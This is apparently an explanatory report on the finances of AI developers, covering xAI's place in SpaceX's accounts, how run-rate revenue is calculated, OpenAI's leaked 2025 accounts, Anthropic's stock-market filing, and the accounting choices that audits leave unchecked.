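The segment includes the social network X as well as xAI, and X's advertising brought in most of the segment's revenue in 2025. Without that advertising, the segment supplied 6.7% of SpaceX's revenue, or about $1.25 billion, according to Morningstar's *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing*. *xAI burned $6.4B last year* (2026) reported that subscriptions to X and Grok combined accounted for $365 million of the segment's revenue growth that year. SpaceX gave no separate figure for Grok subscriptions or for sales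 of xAI's models to software developers, which led The Innovation Attorney to call the segment "a financial black box".

By autumn the segment had turned profitable, according to Hargreaves Lansdown's *SpaceX (Q3 Results)* (2026), but this is little evidence about whether Grok is profitable. *SpaceX quarterly revenue jumps, beats estimates as AI business surges* (Sriram, 2026) reported that most of the revenue came from renting out computing capacity to Anthropic, Google and the start-up Reflection AI. According to the May filing, Anthropic would pay $1.25 billion a month until May 2029. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the third quarter, it supplied $3.75 billion, about half of the segment's revenue. SpaceX could be losing heavily on its own models and covering the loss with rent from a competitor.

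Outsiders also learned the price of one of Anthropic's largest contracts from this filing, five months before Anthropic's own registration statement became public.

### Run-rate revenue

Private developers that publish no accounts still like to announce their run-rate revenue, or annualised revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year. Anthropic stated its formula when it filed to go public, and The National Law Review (2026) reproduced it:

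run-rate = 13 × (usage fees over the last 28 days) + 12 × (monthly subscription fees)

A developer with $800 million in usage fees over the last 28 days and $200 million in monthly subscriptions would have a run-rate of $12.8 billion. The usage fees are multiplied by 13, because thirteen 28-day periods make 364 days, which gives $10.4 billion. The subscriptions are multiplied by 12, which gives $2.4 billion. OpenAI also combines its current subscriptions with a yearly projection of recent usage, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI Trails Internal Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (2026).

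A run-rate can be much higher than anything the company has earned. Suppose revenue grows 15% a month and reaches $100 million in the latest month. It was $87 million the month before, $76 million the month before that, and so on. The total for the past twelve months is

100 × (1 + 1/1.15 + 1/1.15² + … + 1/1.15¹¹) ≈ $623 million

The run-rate is 12 × $100 million, or $1,200 million, about 1.9 times as much. With growth of 5% a month the ratio would be about 1.3, and with no growth it would be 1.

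The run-rate is also not a good forecast. It would match revenue over the next twelve months only if growth stopped at once. If revenue kept growing by 15% a month, the company would take in about $3.3 billion over the next year, nearly three times its run-rate. A short measuring period also magnifies anything unusual. If a customer runs a single $50 million job during those 28 days and never returns, Anthropic's formula adds $650 million to the run-rate.

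OpenAI claimed $20 billion of annualised revenue in 2025, and its audited revenue for the year was $13.07 billion. Growth alone can explain the difference, which Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Growing Fast. Its Losses Are Growing Faster* put down to "funky business math". Steady growth of 9% a month would make annualised revenue at the end of the year about 1.5 times the year's total, which matches the ratio between the two figures. The claim also fits TechSpot's report that monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion by the end of the year. The $20 billion was probably an accurate run-rate, and it misled only readers who took it for the year's sales.

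A larger mistake followed on 29 September, when Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's run-rate had grown more than 70% since the start of the third quarter and was near $70 billion. Nine days later, in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, Mills corrected the figure to $50 billion and attributed the higher number to an attempt to count partner sales the way Anthropic does. Business Today's *OpenAI revenue correction exposes $20 billion estimate gap* (2026) instead attributed it to investors applying the 70% growth to the wrong starting point.

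Figures from August support the second explanation. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, had shown staff that the run-rate was up 35% since the quarter began, and it had recently passed $40 billion, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI CFO Sarah Frier Tells Employees Not To Worry About Anthropic's IPO*. The run-rate must have been about $30 billion at the start of July. Growth of 70% from there gives about $50 billion, while 70% growth from August's $40 billion gives $68 billion. The way partner sales were counted may also have contributed. Nobody outside the company could settle the question, because OpenAI had published no accounts to compare with the claim.

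### The leak of OpenAI's 2025 accounts

On 15 June 2026 the writer Ed Zitron, a persistent critic of the AI industry, published figures from OpenAI's audited accounts in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion*. He said he had seen the documents and that the Financial Times had independently verified them. The newspaper confirmed the main figures with its own sources. OpenAI declined to comment.

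The confirmation matters because Zitron had an obvious point of view. But readers still had the accounts second-hand, and Zitron's article lists the main lines without the auditor's report or the notes that explain how the company arrived at its figures. Zitron also put one large charge at $41.55 billion, while the newspaper's source put it at roughly $30 billion. Zitron's figure includes a liability for warrants, which are rights to buy shares at a set price, and this may partly explain the difference.

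### Four losses for one year

Within days of the leak, readers could find four different figures for OpenAI's 2025 loss. All four could be right, because they measure different things. The table follows Zitron's figures from revenue down to the headline loss. The line for interest and other items is the remainder after subtracting the other lines. The steps don't add up exactly because of rounding.

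| Step | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.07 |
| Cost of providing the service | −7.50 |
| Research and development | −19.18 |
| Sales and marketing | −5.73 |
| Administration | −1.57 |
| Operating loss | −20.92 |
| Fair-value charge | −41.55 |
| Interest and other items | +2.12 |
| Net loss | −60.35 |
| Part of the loss that falls on other owners | +21.82 |
| Net loss attributable to OpenAI | −38.53 |

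The operating loss of $20.92 billion is the amount by which the costs of running the business exceeded revenue. Of the four figures, it is the best for judging whether OpenAI sells its products for more than it spends on making them, and the easiest to compare with other companies. In 2024 the operating loss was $8.78 billion on revenue of $3.7 billion, so OpenAI lost $2.37 for every dollar of sales, compared with $1.60 in 2025.

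The fair-value charge accounts for most of the step to the net loss. It is a loss that a company books, without paying out any cash, when something it owes rises in value. Before OpenAI finished restructuring in October 2025, its investors held rights that could convert into a stake in the company. US accounting rules treat such rights as debts, so a rise in OpenAI's value increased its reported loss. For example, if an investor paid $100 for a right and OpenAI's value then doubled, the right would be worth about $200 and OpenAI would book a loss of about $100. The Financial Times' source did not expect the charge to recur, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Financials Leaked Ahead Of IPO?* (2026).

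The net loss is therefore a poor guide to what OpenAI spends, and it probably misled Zitron. Before the leak, Zitron estimated OpenAI's costs from Microsoft's accounts, which include Microsoft's share of OpenAI's results. In Where's Your Ed At's *OpenAI Burned $4.1 Billion More Than We Knew*, Zitron assumed a loss of $12 billion for the third quarter of 2025 and inferred operating costs of more than $15 billion. If so, the other three quarters would have averaged little more than $6 billion each, because the audited costs for the whole year were $34 billion. Much of the $12 billion was more likely a fair-value charge.

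OpenAI's accountants divided the $60.35 billion loss among its owners and attributed $38.53 billion of it to holders of the parent's shares. This is ordinary accounting, though Zitron described it as removing costs and found it unclear. If a parent owns 70% of a subsidiary that loses $100, the group's accounts include the whole $100, then assign $70 to the parent and $30 to the subsidiary's other owners. The headline that losses had grown nearly eightfold, from $5.09 billion, used the attributable loss. Over the same year the operating loss grew 2.4-fold and revenue 3.5-fold.

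The Financial Times' figure of about $8 billion leaves out the fair-value charge and other costs that OpenAI did not pay in cash. Exame's *Por que a OpenAI, do ChatGPT, perdeu US$ 39 bilhões* (2026) names two of these other costs, staff pay in shares and computing covered by Microsoft credits. No line in the leaked accounts matches the $8 billion, and no public breakdown shows how it was calculated. Getting to it from the operating loss would require removing about $12.9 billion in costs, or 38% of OpenAI's total.

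The charge can't be subtracted in full from OpenAI's attributable loss, because part of it fell on the other owners. Subtracting the source's $30 billion from the $38.53 billion loss gives $8.5 billion. That leaves only about $0.5 billion for all the other items, yet Zitron had reported share-based pay of $2.5 billion for the first half of 2025 alone. Subtracting Zitron's larger charge gives an absurd result, a profit of $3 billion.

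The $8 billion gives a rough idea of how fast OpenAI was using up its money, but it understates the cost of running the business. It leaves out the shares OpenAI pays staff, although Gizmodo took it as the loss without one-time costs. OpenAI issues these shares every year, and each new one leaves existing owners with a smaller part of the company. The figure also leaves out computing that OpenAI used and paid for with credits, and once those run out it will need cash for the same work.

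### OpenAI's latest claims and its planned listing

OpenAI's revenue rose almost 50% from the second quarter of 2026 to the third, to $10 billion, but its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion, according to *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026). The company chooses which costs an adjusted figure leaves out. With share-based pay included, the operating loss was about $13.5 billion, as Sky News Arabia (2026) reported from the Financial Times, nearly two-thirds of the operating loss for all of 2025. The quarter's $10.9 billion may not be comparable with the $8 billion for 2025, because the two figures may leave out different costs.

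OpenAI's revenue claims are at least consistent with one another. If its annual run-rate rose steadily from about $30 billion in early July to $50 billion at the end of September, it averaged about $39 billion, which implies third-quarter revenue of close to $10 billion. The run-rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below OpenAI's internal outlook, according to the Hindustan Times. If it stays there, revenue will be about $12.5 billion for the fourth quarter and about $35 billion for the year, which is what OpenAI has told investors to expect. To meet its forecast of $105 billion for 2027, OpenAI would need an average run-rate more than twice November's. The consistency suggests that the figures come from the same books, but only an auditor can test whether those books are right.

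The figures for cash are harder to interpret. OpenAI expected to burn $45 billion in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). It also said that it had ended September with more than $130 billion "on its balance sheet", in the Hindustan Times' words. That could mean cash or total assets, which can differ widely. At the end of 2025, by Zitron's account, OpenAI had just over $50 billion in assets, less than half of it in cash.

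OpenAI's stock market listing, which would replace these claims with published accounts, has been delayed. When the company filed confidentially in June 2026, it hoped to list that year. In August Friar told staff to expect a listing in 2027, though perhaps sooner, and in September Sam Altman called it "an ill-advised moment to go public", citing safety concerns. By December the target was the first half of 2027. OpenAI was also struggling to close a funding round. It had lowered the amount it sought from $30 billion to as much as $20 billion, and the valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion.

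All of OpenAI's revenue and loss figures for 2026 are unaudited, and most became public through unnamed people or leaked documents. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027, its filing will probably include audited accounts for 2026, and readers will be able to compare its quarterly claims with the total for the year. Investors may have only a few weeks to read those accounts, since Anthropic made its registration statement public 24 days before its shares began trading.

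## What did Anthropic's stock-market filing show about profitability?

Anthropic's accounts are the first from a frontier developer that sells little except AI. They show an operating profit in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss in the third. Whether the company is profitable depends on which costs a reader counts and how far ahead they look.

### How the SEC reviewed the filing

On 1 June 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft of its registration statement and could go public once the SEC had finished its review. SEC staff review a draft by sending the company written questions, such as why it counts a sale when it does or what a measure it invented means. The company answers, often by changing the text. Anthropic confidentially amended its draft five times before filing publicly on 26 October. It filed another amendment on 2 November,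 and its shares began trading on 19 November.

SEC staff work from documents and don't inspect the company's ledgers or call its customers. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard warning that the SEC has not judged whether the prospectus is accurate or adequate, and that claiming otherwise is a criminal offence.

The threat of lawsuits probably does more to keep a filing truthful. If a registration statement contains a material falsehood, people who bought the shares can sue the company without proving that anyone meant to deceive them. They can also sue the banks that sold the shares, and the auditor over the accounts it audited, unless those firms can show that they checked with reasonable care. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley led a group of 22 banks in Anthropic's sale, and each bank therefore had a reason to question the company closely.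 A company faces much less legal danger over what it writes in a risk report.

### What changed between the drafts

The National Law Review published a comparison of Anthropic's first confidential draft with its public filing, to find the kinds of edits companies usually make after SEC comments.

The table of contractual obligations lists what a company has already promised to pay. Anthropic left it blank in the first draft, in all five confidential amendments and in the public filing of 26 October. The first draft had separate lines for property leases, equipment leases and purchase commitments. The public version replaced the two lease lines with the accounting categories of operating leases and finance leases, and had much longer footnotes. On 2 November Anthropic filled in the table, and the total was $895.4 billion.

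An SEC question could well explain the new headings, because staff often ask companies to follow the standard categories, but it explains the blanks less well. Anthropic was signing contracts throughout the review, and its purchase commitments grew from $55 billion at the end of 2025 to about $314 billion by the end of September. It might have left a table empty because any figure would soon be wrong. The National Law Review acknowledges that some edits reflect new business or a manager's preference.

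The public filing also left the third-quarter results blank, and some investors suspected bad news. The National Law Review thought this unlikely, since a company that wanted to hide the quarter could have ended its accounts at June and left no visible gaps. On 13 November, the June accounts would have become too old to use anyway. thezvi argued that 26 days is very little time to prepare quarterly accounts to the standard of a registration statement. The results arrived a week later, but Anthropic's run-rate revenue for October was still missing.

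The SEC's letters to Anthropic and the company's replies should soon give outsiders better evidence than the edits to its filing. The SEC publishes this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December 2026 at the earliest.

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that large parts of the commercial contracts in the 33 exhibits are blacked out, including chip prices and the revenue targets that Anthropic must meet to receive money from Google. The rules let a company omit terms that it keeps private and judges immaterial, but SEC staff can ask to see the full text. No regulator had that power over the cuts Anthropic made to METR's study of its research.

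### Which figures an auditor has checked

Anthropic changed auditors before the filing. The exhibits include a letter from the former auditor and consents from two auditors. A company needs an accounting firm's consent to include the firm's audit opinion in a registration statement, so two firms probably each audited some of the years. US rules also require the company to disclose any disagreement with a former auditor, and the auditor must state in its letter whether it agrees with the company's account.

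The SEC requires audited results for the last three full years, here 2023 to 2025. It doesn't require audits of part-year results, which companies ordinarily present unaudited. The audit opinions therefore cover years when Anthropic was small and losing a lot of money. They leave out the operating profit that made headlines and nearly 90% of the revenue Anthropic has ever reported. The first audit of a full year at Anthropic's present scale will cover 2026 and is due in early 2027.

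Anthropic's managers and auditor must first report on its internal controls, the procedures meant to catch errors and fraud, in early 2028, because newly listed companies are exempt until their second annual report. A company whose revenue has grown more than tenfold in a year could plausibly have weak controls, because its billing and bookkeeping have had to grow at the same pace.

### The results

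The table combines figures that several outlets took from the filing and its amendment. The figures for the first quarter of 2026 are the half-year figures minus the second-quarter figures, and the second-to-last column is the net loss minus the operating result.

| Period | Revenue ($bn) | Operating result ($bn) | Items outside operations ($bn) | Net loss ($bn) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 4.59 | −8.1 | −33.8 | −41.9 |
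| First quarter 2026 | 4.73 | −1.67 | −12.8 | −14.4 |
| Second quarter 2026 | 11.56 | +0.97 | −67.3 | −66.3 |
| Third quarter 2026 | 16.96 | −0.57 | −22.7 | −23.3 |

Most of the improvement came from computing costs growing more slowly than revenue. A leaked draft, described in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026), put computing costs at $7.33 billion in 2025, or $1.60 for every dollar of revenue. In the first half of 2026 they were nearly $9 billion, or about 55 cents per dollar. Sales, marketing and partnerships cost another 20 cents, mostly in fees to the cloud companies that resell Claude, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). Everything else, chiefly staff, cost about 29 cents. Anthropic therefore spent $1.04 for every dollar of revenue, compared with $2.76 in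 2025.

With share-based pay included, OpenAI lost about $13.5 billion on $10 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or $1.35 for each dollar of sales, compared with about 3 cents for Anthropic. The two companies count partner sales differently, but this hardly affects the size of the loss, because Anthropic records the partner's fee as both revenue and a cost.

### From a $693 million loss to an $80.7 billion one

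Anthropic's net loss for the first half of 2026 was more than a hundred times its operating loss, based on the totals in Kahawatungu's *Anthropic S-1 IPO Filing* (2026).

| First half of 2026 | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Revenue | 16,286 |
| Operating costs | −16,979 |
| Operating loss | −693 |
| Fair-value changes | −72,388 |
| Everything else, by subtraction | −7,667 |
| Net loss | −80,748 |

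The fair-value changes, like OpenAI's charge for 2025, arose because investors held rights that could convert into shares, and such rights count as debt until they convert. At Anthropic, these rights included convertible notes, which are loans that turn into shares.

Suppose an investor lends $10 billion on notes that convert into 2% of a company worth $500 billion. The company's value then rises to $965 billion, Anthropic's valuation in its May 2026 funding round. The 2% is now worth $19.3 billion, so on paper the company owes $9.3 billion more, and it books a loss of that amount. When the notes convert, the $19.3 billion debt becomes shareholders' capital. Net of the earlier $9.3 billion loss, shareholders' capital has risen by $10 billion, as if the investor had bought shares at the start.

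The loss therefore eventually cancels out. It does reflect a real cost to the other owners, who gave up 2% of the company for $10 billion when they could later have sold the same stake for almost twice as much. But they fixed that cost when they agreed to the terms, and it has nothing to do with whether selling Claude is profitable. The timing also fits, since most of the 2026 charge fell in the second quarter, when the May round took place.

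The same rise in value can appear as a gain in an investor's accounts. Amazon, which has invested about $18 billion in Anthropic, booked a gain of $16.8 billion on its stake in the first quarter, according to *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026).

The last $7.67 billion is harder to explain. It is more than Anthropic's revenue for all of 2025, and it appears below the operating line, where companies record interest, tax and the costs of raising money.

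Interest can account for only a little of it. Under Anthropic's largest known borrowing arrangement, the chipmaker Broadcom agreed to accept up to $42 billion of notes at 9% a year. The agreement took effect on 31 March, so even if Anthropic had issued every note that day, the interest by the end of June would have been under $1 billion. A company with an operating loss is also unlikely to owe billions in tax.

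Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that the fair-value charge for the year had reached $94.3 billion by the end of the third quarter, so about $21.9 billion of it fell in that quarter. That leaves only about $0.8 billion of other items for the quarter, whereas a regular cost would have come to nearly $4 billion.

The most likely explanation is a one-off loss from the fundraising. If an investor has the right to buy notes on terms agreed earlier, and the company has become more valuable since, the notes may be worth $8 billion when the investor pays $5 billion for them. The company must record the $3 billion gap as a loss immediately, separately from later changes in value. Anthropic's agreements with Amazon and Google do provide money in stages, but Anthropic blacked out several of the prices at which notes convert, so outsiders can't check whether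 the gap was this large. This explanation is an inference from the totals, and part of the sum may be fees.

### The adjusted profit

Anthropic also reported an adjusted operating profit of $1.6 billion for the first half, about 10% of revenue. This measure excludes share-based pay and non-cash gifts to charity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). Since the unadjusted result was a loss of $693 million, the excluded costs must total about $2.3 billion, or 14% of revenue.

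Anthropic's adjusted profit excluded more costs in the third quarter. The adjusted margin was about 15%, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth* (2026). That implies an adjusted profit of about $2.5 billion and excluded costs of about $3.1 billion. About $2 billion of those costs was a charge for a programme under which Anthropic matches donations, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (2026).

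The case for excluding donation matching from costs is stronger than the case for excluding share-based pay. A company can stop matching donations once its commitments run out, and the gifts don't help it run its models. Staff who receive shares would want cash if the shares stopped, and existing owners already face considerable dilution. Anthropic has 1.77 billion stock options outstanding, roughly a tenth of its fully diluted shares, and has set aside up to 2.95 billion more shares for a new plan.

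A fairer measure would exclude the donations but count share-based pay as an expense. By that measure, Anthropic made about $1.4 billion in the third quarter, around 8% of revenue, which is about half the margin it advertised.

### The third-quarter loss

Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead. In the third quarter, customers wanted more than it had booked, so it bought an extra $5 billion of capacity on short-term contracts that cost significantly more than its long-term ones. Total computing costs for the quarter were about $10 billion.

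Anthropic has not disclosed how large the premium was, but it need not have been large to cause the loss. If all $5 billion fell in that quarter and the short-term price was 13% above the long-term one, the same capacity at long-term prices would have cost about $570 million less, and Anthropic would have broken even. The donation charge was also more than three times the loss. The swing from profit to loss is therefore weak evidence about whether the underlying business got worse.

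The filing shows how hard it is for Anthropic to buy the right amount of computing power. If it orders too little, it pays a premium or turns customers away, and if it orders too much, it pays for idle chips. Quarter-over-quarter revenue growth slowed from 144% in the second quarter to 47% in the third. Customers still want more than the company planned for, but their demand is nearly impossible to forecast a year ahead at these growth rates.

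### Cash

Anthropic had raised $141.1 billion since its founding and still had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, so it had used up only $9.4 billion in total. Its operations generated $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, after using $1.5 billion in the same period a year earlier.

A company can have an operating loss and still take in cash because some costs take no cash. Adding back the $2.3 billion of share-based pay and gifts turns Anthropic's loss into the $1.6 billion adjusted profit. The other $2.3 billion of the gap between the loss and the cash inflow must come from further differences between accounting results and cash flow, such as customers who paid in advance or suppliers that Anthropic had not yet paid.

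The Broadcom notes will add to these differences. Each quarter, Anthropic can use them to settle only the rent it owes on Broadcom's chips, and the interest is added to the debt. At 9% a year, compounded quarterly, $100 of rent grows to about $156 if Anthropic leaves it unpaid for five years. The rate is 13% on notes issued during what the agreement calls a breach period. Rent settled this way reduces profit but doesn't affect cash flow until the debt falls due, so until then cash flow understates the cost of the chips.

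### $900 billion of promises

The commitments seemed to grow with each new document. The draft that leaked in September showed $518 billion of planned spending. The October filing included $417 billion of future leases, according to *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026), and the contracts the filing named added up to roughly $637 billion. The November table showed $895.4 billion, and a later version $900.9 billion. Some of the increase is new business and some comes from a wider definition, so these figures don't all measure the same thing.

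Anthropic owes Broadcom the most, about $161 billion for equipment leases. It owes Google about $121 billion, SpaceX's AI division up to $120.5 billion and Amazon about $110 billion. Anthropic has to pay much of this whether or not it uses the capacity. The total leaves out another $150 billion to $175 billion under deals without fixed prices, mostly for Google's chips.

The payment schedule matters more than the total. The Standard's *Anthropic's loss shrinks, revenue jumps ahead of blockbuster IPO* reports that about $69.8 billion falls due in the 12 months after September and $447.5 billion by the end of 2030. Anthropic's cash would cover the first year's payments almost twice over, but those payments are slightly more than four times its third-quarter revenue.

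A rough calculation shows how much growth this requires. Apart from computing and the donation charge, Anthropic spent about 33 cents per dollar of revenue in the third quarter. If that share stays the same and the $69.8 billion is its whole computing bill, it breaks even on revenue of about $104 billion over the 12 months:

0.67 × revenue = $69.8 billion

To reach that total, revenue would have to grow by between 17% and 18% a quarter, well under half the third-quarter rate. If it grew by 10% a quarter, revenue would be about $87 billion, with an operating loss of about $11 billion that Anthropic could afford. The assumption about the computing bill is generous, since half of the third quarter's bill came from capacity that Anthropic had not booked in advance.

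The commitments grow later, averaging about $116 billion a year from October 2027 to the end of 2030. A company that had stopped growing at $87 billion would not survive that for long without new money or new terms from its suppliers.

Customers have made no matching commitments. Two of them supplied nearly a quarter of Anthropic's revenue in 2025 without long-term contracts. In the first nine months of 2026, the top five together supplied about a quarter. Anthropic now depends less on any one customer, but it could still lose most of its revenue much faster than it could cut its costs.

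### Is Anthropic profitable?

Thezvi calls Anthropic profitable "for the purposes that matter most", citing its second-quarter operating income, adjusted profit and cash flow. Operating income was the strongest evidence because it alone counted non-cash costs such as share-based pay, but the third-quarter accounts, published after Thezvi wrote, removed that support. Over the first nine months of 2026, Anthropic had an operating loss of about $1.26 billion, nearly 4% of revenue. "Close to break-even" describes that result better than "profitable", and far better than a headline about a $104 billion loss.

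SemiAnalysis, a research firm that thezvi quotes, called Anthropic's growth probably the most efficient scaling of a business in the history of capitalism, because the company had used so little cash. That is a fair description of the past, but it leaves out the commitments Anthropic needs to keep growing.

Anthropic warned in its filing that "our losses will continue". This is weaker evidence than it looks, because shareholders can sue a company for leaving out a risk but rarely for exaggerating one. Lawyers therefore make these passages as pessimistic as they can, and the filing has 88 risk factors. Still, Anthropic gave a specific reason for its warning. It expects its costs to rise as it invests in growth, and the table of obligations supports this.

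Jay Goldberg, an analyst at Seaport Research Partners, expected Anthropic to return to profit for a quarter or two and then slip back into losses. That is consistent with the payment schedule, because new long-term capacity should replace expensive short-term capacity, which would help profits at first, but the payments then keep rising. Goldberg would be wrong if revenue kept growing at close to 20% a quarter through 2027, and nobody, including Anthropic, has good evidence on whether it will.

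Reuters reported that some investors lowered their valuation of Anthropic from about $2 trillion to about $1.5 trillion after the company disclosed financial details at an event in the autumn. Lenders are more cautious than shareholders. Anthropic's bonds are rated BB+, one notch below investment grade, which means the rating agency expects repayment but sees a real chance that a few bad years would prevent it.

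## What does a financial audit leave unchecked?

An auditor's opinion covers whether a company's accounts follow accounting rules, which leave managers some choices. Two companies with the same customers and costs can therefore report different revenue and margins, and both can get a clean opinion. Investor documents also contain a lot that the opinion doesn't cover, including most of what an AI company writes about its technology.

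### Gross and net revenue

Anthropic counts the full price of a sale made through a cloud partner (the gross method), while OpenAI leaves out the partner's share (the net method). The choice depends on whether the company controls the service that the customer buys, which makes it the "principal" and lets it record the whole price, or only arranges the sale as an "agent" and records a commission. Anthropic regards itself as the principal because it sets the prices and delivers the service, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic IPO prospectus lays bare deep dependence on Big Tech partners* (2026).

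Francine McKenna, an accounting professor quoted in Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, said that two companies with the same business model can reach different conclusions. Their contracts and their arguments to the SEC may differ.

Suppose a customer pays $100 through a marketplace that keeps $25, and the computing costs $40.

| | Gross | Net |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $100 | $75 |
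| Computing | −$40 | −$40 |
| Marketplace fee | −$25 | Already taken off |
| Profit | $35 | $35 |
| Profit as a share of revenue | 35% | 47% |

The profit is $35 either way. Anthropic's method gives more revenue and a lower profit margin, but a higher gross margin, which is the share of revenue left after the direct cost of providing the service. Anthropic books the marketplace's cut as a marketing expense rather than a direct cost, so the gross margin on this sale is 60%, compared with 47% under the net method. An investor who values companies at 20 times their revenue would pay a third more for the business that reports gross revenue.

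According to a Reuters analysis in Business Standard, Anthropic sold about $2.16 billion through the marketplaces in 2025 and paid roughly $351 million in fees, or about 16% of those sales. Subtracting the fees would have cut its revenue for the year by about 8%, which is within the 6% to 10% range that a person familiar with Anthropic's finances gave Axios.

The effect has probably grown since. In the first half of 2026, partner fees were $2.7 billion higher than a year earlier, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing opens the books*, and marketplaces brought in 48% of revenue. Subtracting $2.7 billion would cut revenue by 17%. If the marketplaces received all of it, they kept about 35 cents of each dollar they brought in, twice the rate of the year before. Some of the money may have gone to other partners, but outsiders can't tell because Anthropic does not disclose what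 it pays each cloud company or earns through each, as Strauss and O'Reilly (2026) complain in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*.

OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's accounting method inflates Anthropic's revenue by billions of dollars. Anthropic says the method follows established practice. OpenAI does not consistently report net revenue either. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic before the IPO* reports that OpenAI records its own sales before deducting the 20% it pays Microsoft, but counts only its 20% cut when Microsoft sells OpenAI's models through the Azure cloud.

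### Which computing is a cost of sales?

AI developers use similar chips to answer customers and to train new models, so dividing the costs between the two takes judgment. They book the cost of answering customers as "cost of revenue", which lowers gross margin, and the cost of training as research and development, which doesn't.

On its own split, OpenAI had a gross margin of about 43% in 2025, from revenue of $13.07 billion and a cost of revenue of $7.5 billion. The leaked accounts also list $10.59 billion that OpenAI paid Microsoft and booked as research and development, which Zitron takes to be mostly the cost of training. If a share *s* of that money counts as a cost of sales instead, the margin is

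(13.07 − 7.50 − *s* × 10.59) / 13.07

| Share of the $10.59 billion counted as a cost of sales | Gross margin |
|---|---|
| None (OpenAI's split) | 43% |
| 10% | 35% |
| 25% | 22% |
| 50% | 2% |
| All | −38% |

The margin disappears when *s* reaches about 53%.

The argument for counting some training spending as a running cost rather than an investment is that models go out of date quickly. Anthropic disclosed that models released in the six months to September 2026 supplied over 80% of its third-quarter revenue. If a model costs $6 billion to develop and sells for six months, it has to earn $3 billion a quarter to recover that cost. If it sold for three years, like ordinary business software, it would need to earn only $500 million a quarter.

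*Anthropic's S-1*, from the newsletter OnlyCFO, recalculates Anthropic's gross margin for the first half of 2026 by counting half of research and development as a cost of sales. This lowers the margin from about 85% to 55.5%. Counting all research and development would give about 26%. OnlyCFO calls the choice of half arbitrary, and it is, since some of that research went into models that will sell next year and some into ideas that failed.

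Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) ran into the same problem in *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for Epoch AI, which does business with both OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimated that OpenAI made about $2 billion in gross profit during the four months when GPT-5 was its main model. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research in the four months before the launch. By that measure GPT-5 never earned back its development costs, but they concede that there is no conceptually clean way to assign research spending to individual models.

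Free users make it even harder to separate the cost of sales from other spending. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent over $8 billion on answering users in 2025, of which only about $4.5 billion went on people who pay. The gross margin is 39% if all $8 billion counts as a cost of sales, and 66% if serving free users counts as advertising. The 43% in the accounts looks closer to the lower figure, but OpenAI's cost of revenue may also include the cut it pays Microsoft. In that case, some of the computing for free users must be in another line, perhaps marketing. Microsoft's charges under marketing were only $527 million, so most of that computing would have had to come from other suppliers. The published figures don't settle how OpenAI classified the cost of serving free users.

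Anthropic's 335-page prospectus doesn't disclose how the company divides its computing bill between serving customers and its other work. Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026 and booked $2.38 billion as the cost of serving customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. It describes its computing as a single resource shared by all its work. An auditor can ask to see how the company divides the bill, test whether it applies the method consistently and object if the method has no basis in the records, but readers see only the resulting figures.

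None of this changes the operating result, because both kinds of cost are subtracted before it is calculated. The choice between buying computing as a service and leasing equipment does change it. Anthropic used to buy most of its computing as a service from cloud companies and is now leasing much more equipment directly, as Strauss and O'Reilly point out. If a company needs $100 of chips for five years and the supplier charges 9% interest, it will pay about $25.70 a year. If it buys a service, the whole $25.70 is an operating cost. If it signs a finance lease, only $20 a year is an operating cost, and the rest is interest, which is subtracted after the operating result. The company pays the same amount but reports a better operating result. The net result over the five years is the same, but at Anthropic, fair-value charges have made the net result almost impossible to interpret.

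### Suppliers that invest in their customers

A chipmaker invests $10 billion in an AI developer, and the developer spends it on the chipmaker's chips, which cost $4 billion to make. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of revenue and $6 billion of profit and owns a stake worth $10 billion, but its cash has fallen by $4 billion. If the developer later fails, the chipmaker writes off the stake, leaving it with a $4 billion loss overall.

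When a chipmaker invests in an AI developer that buys its chips, the chipmaker can record every transaction correctly. An auditor would check that the chips arrived, that the cash moved and that the stake had a defensible value. But the auditor can't determine how many chips the developer would have bought with its own money, which an investor needs to know to judge demand. newmoney's *Το αδιαφανές πλέγμα των $4 τρισ. που τρομάζει τις κεντρικές τράπεζες*, a Greek account of central banks' worries about AI borrowing, says these deals also make it hard to see who will bear the loss if a borrower can't pay.

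Anthropic is the best-documented example. Amazon has invested about $18 billion in it and may invest up to $15 billion more if certain conditions are met. Google has invested about $23 billion and committed another $20 billion, tied to performance targets. Anthropic has promised to spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by 2036 and $114.5 billion with Google by 2033. Even if both companies invest the full amounts, Amazon's money would cover only 30% of Anthropic's commitment to Amazon, and Google's would cover only 38% of its commitment to Google.

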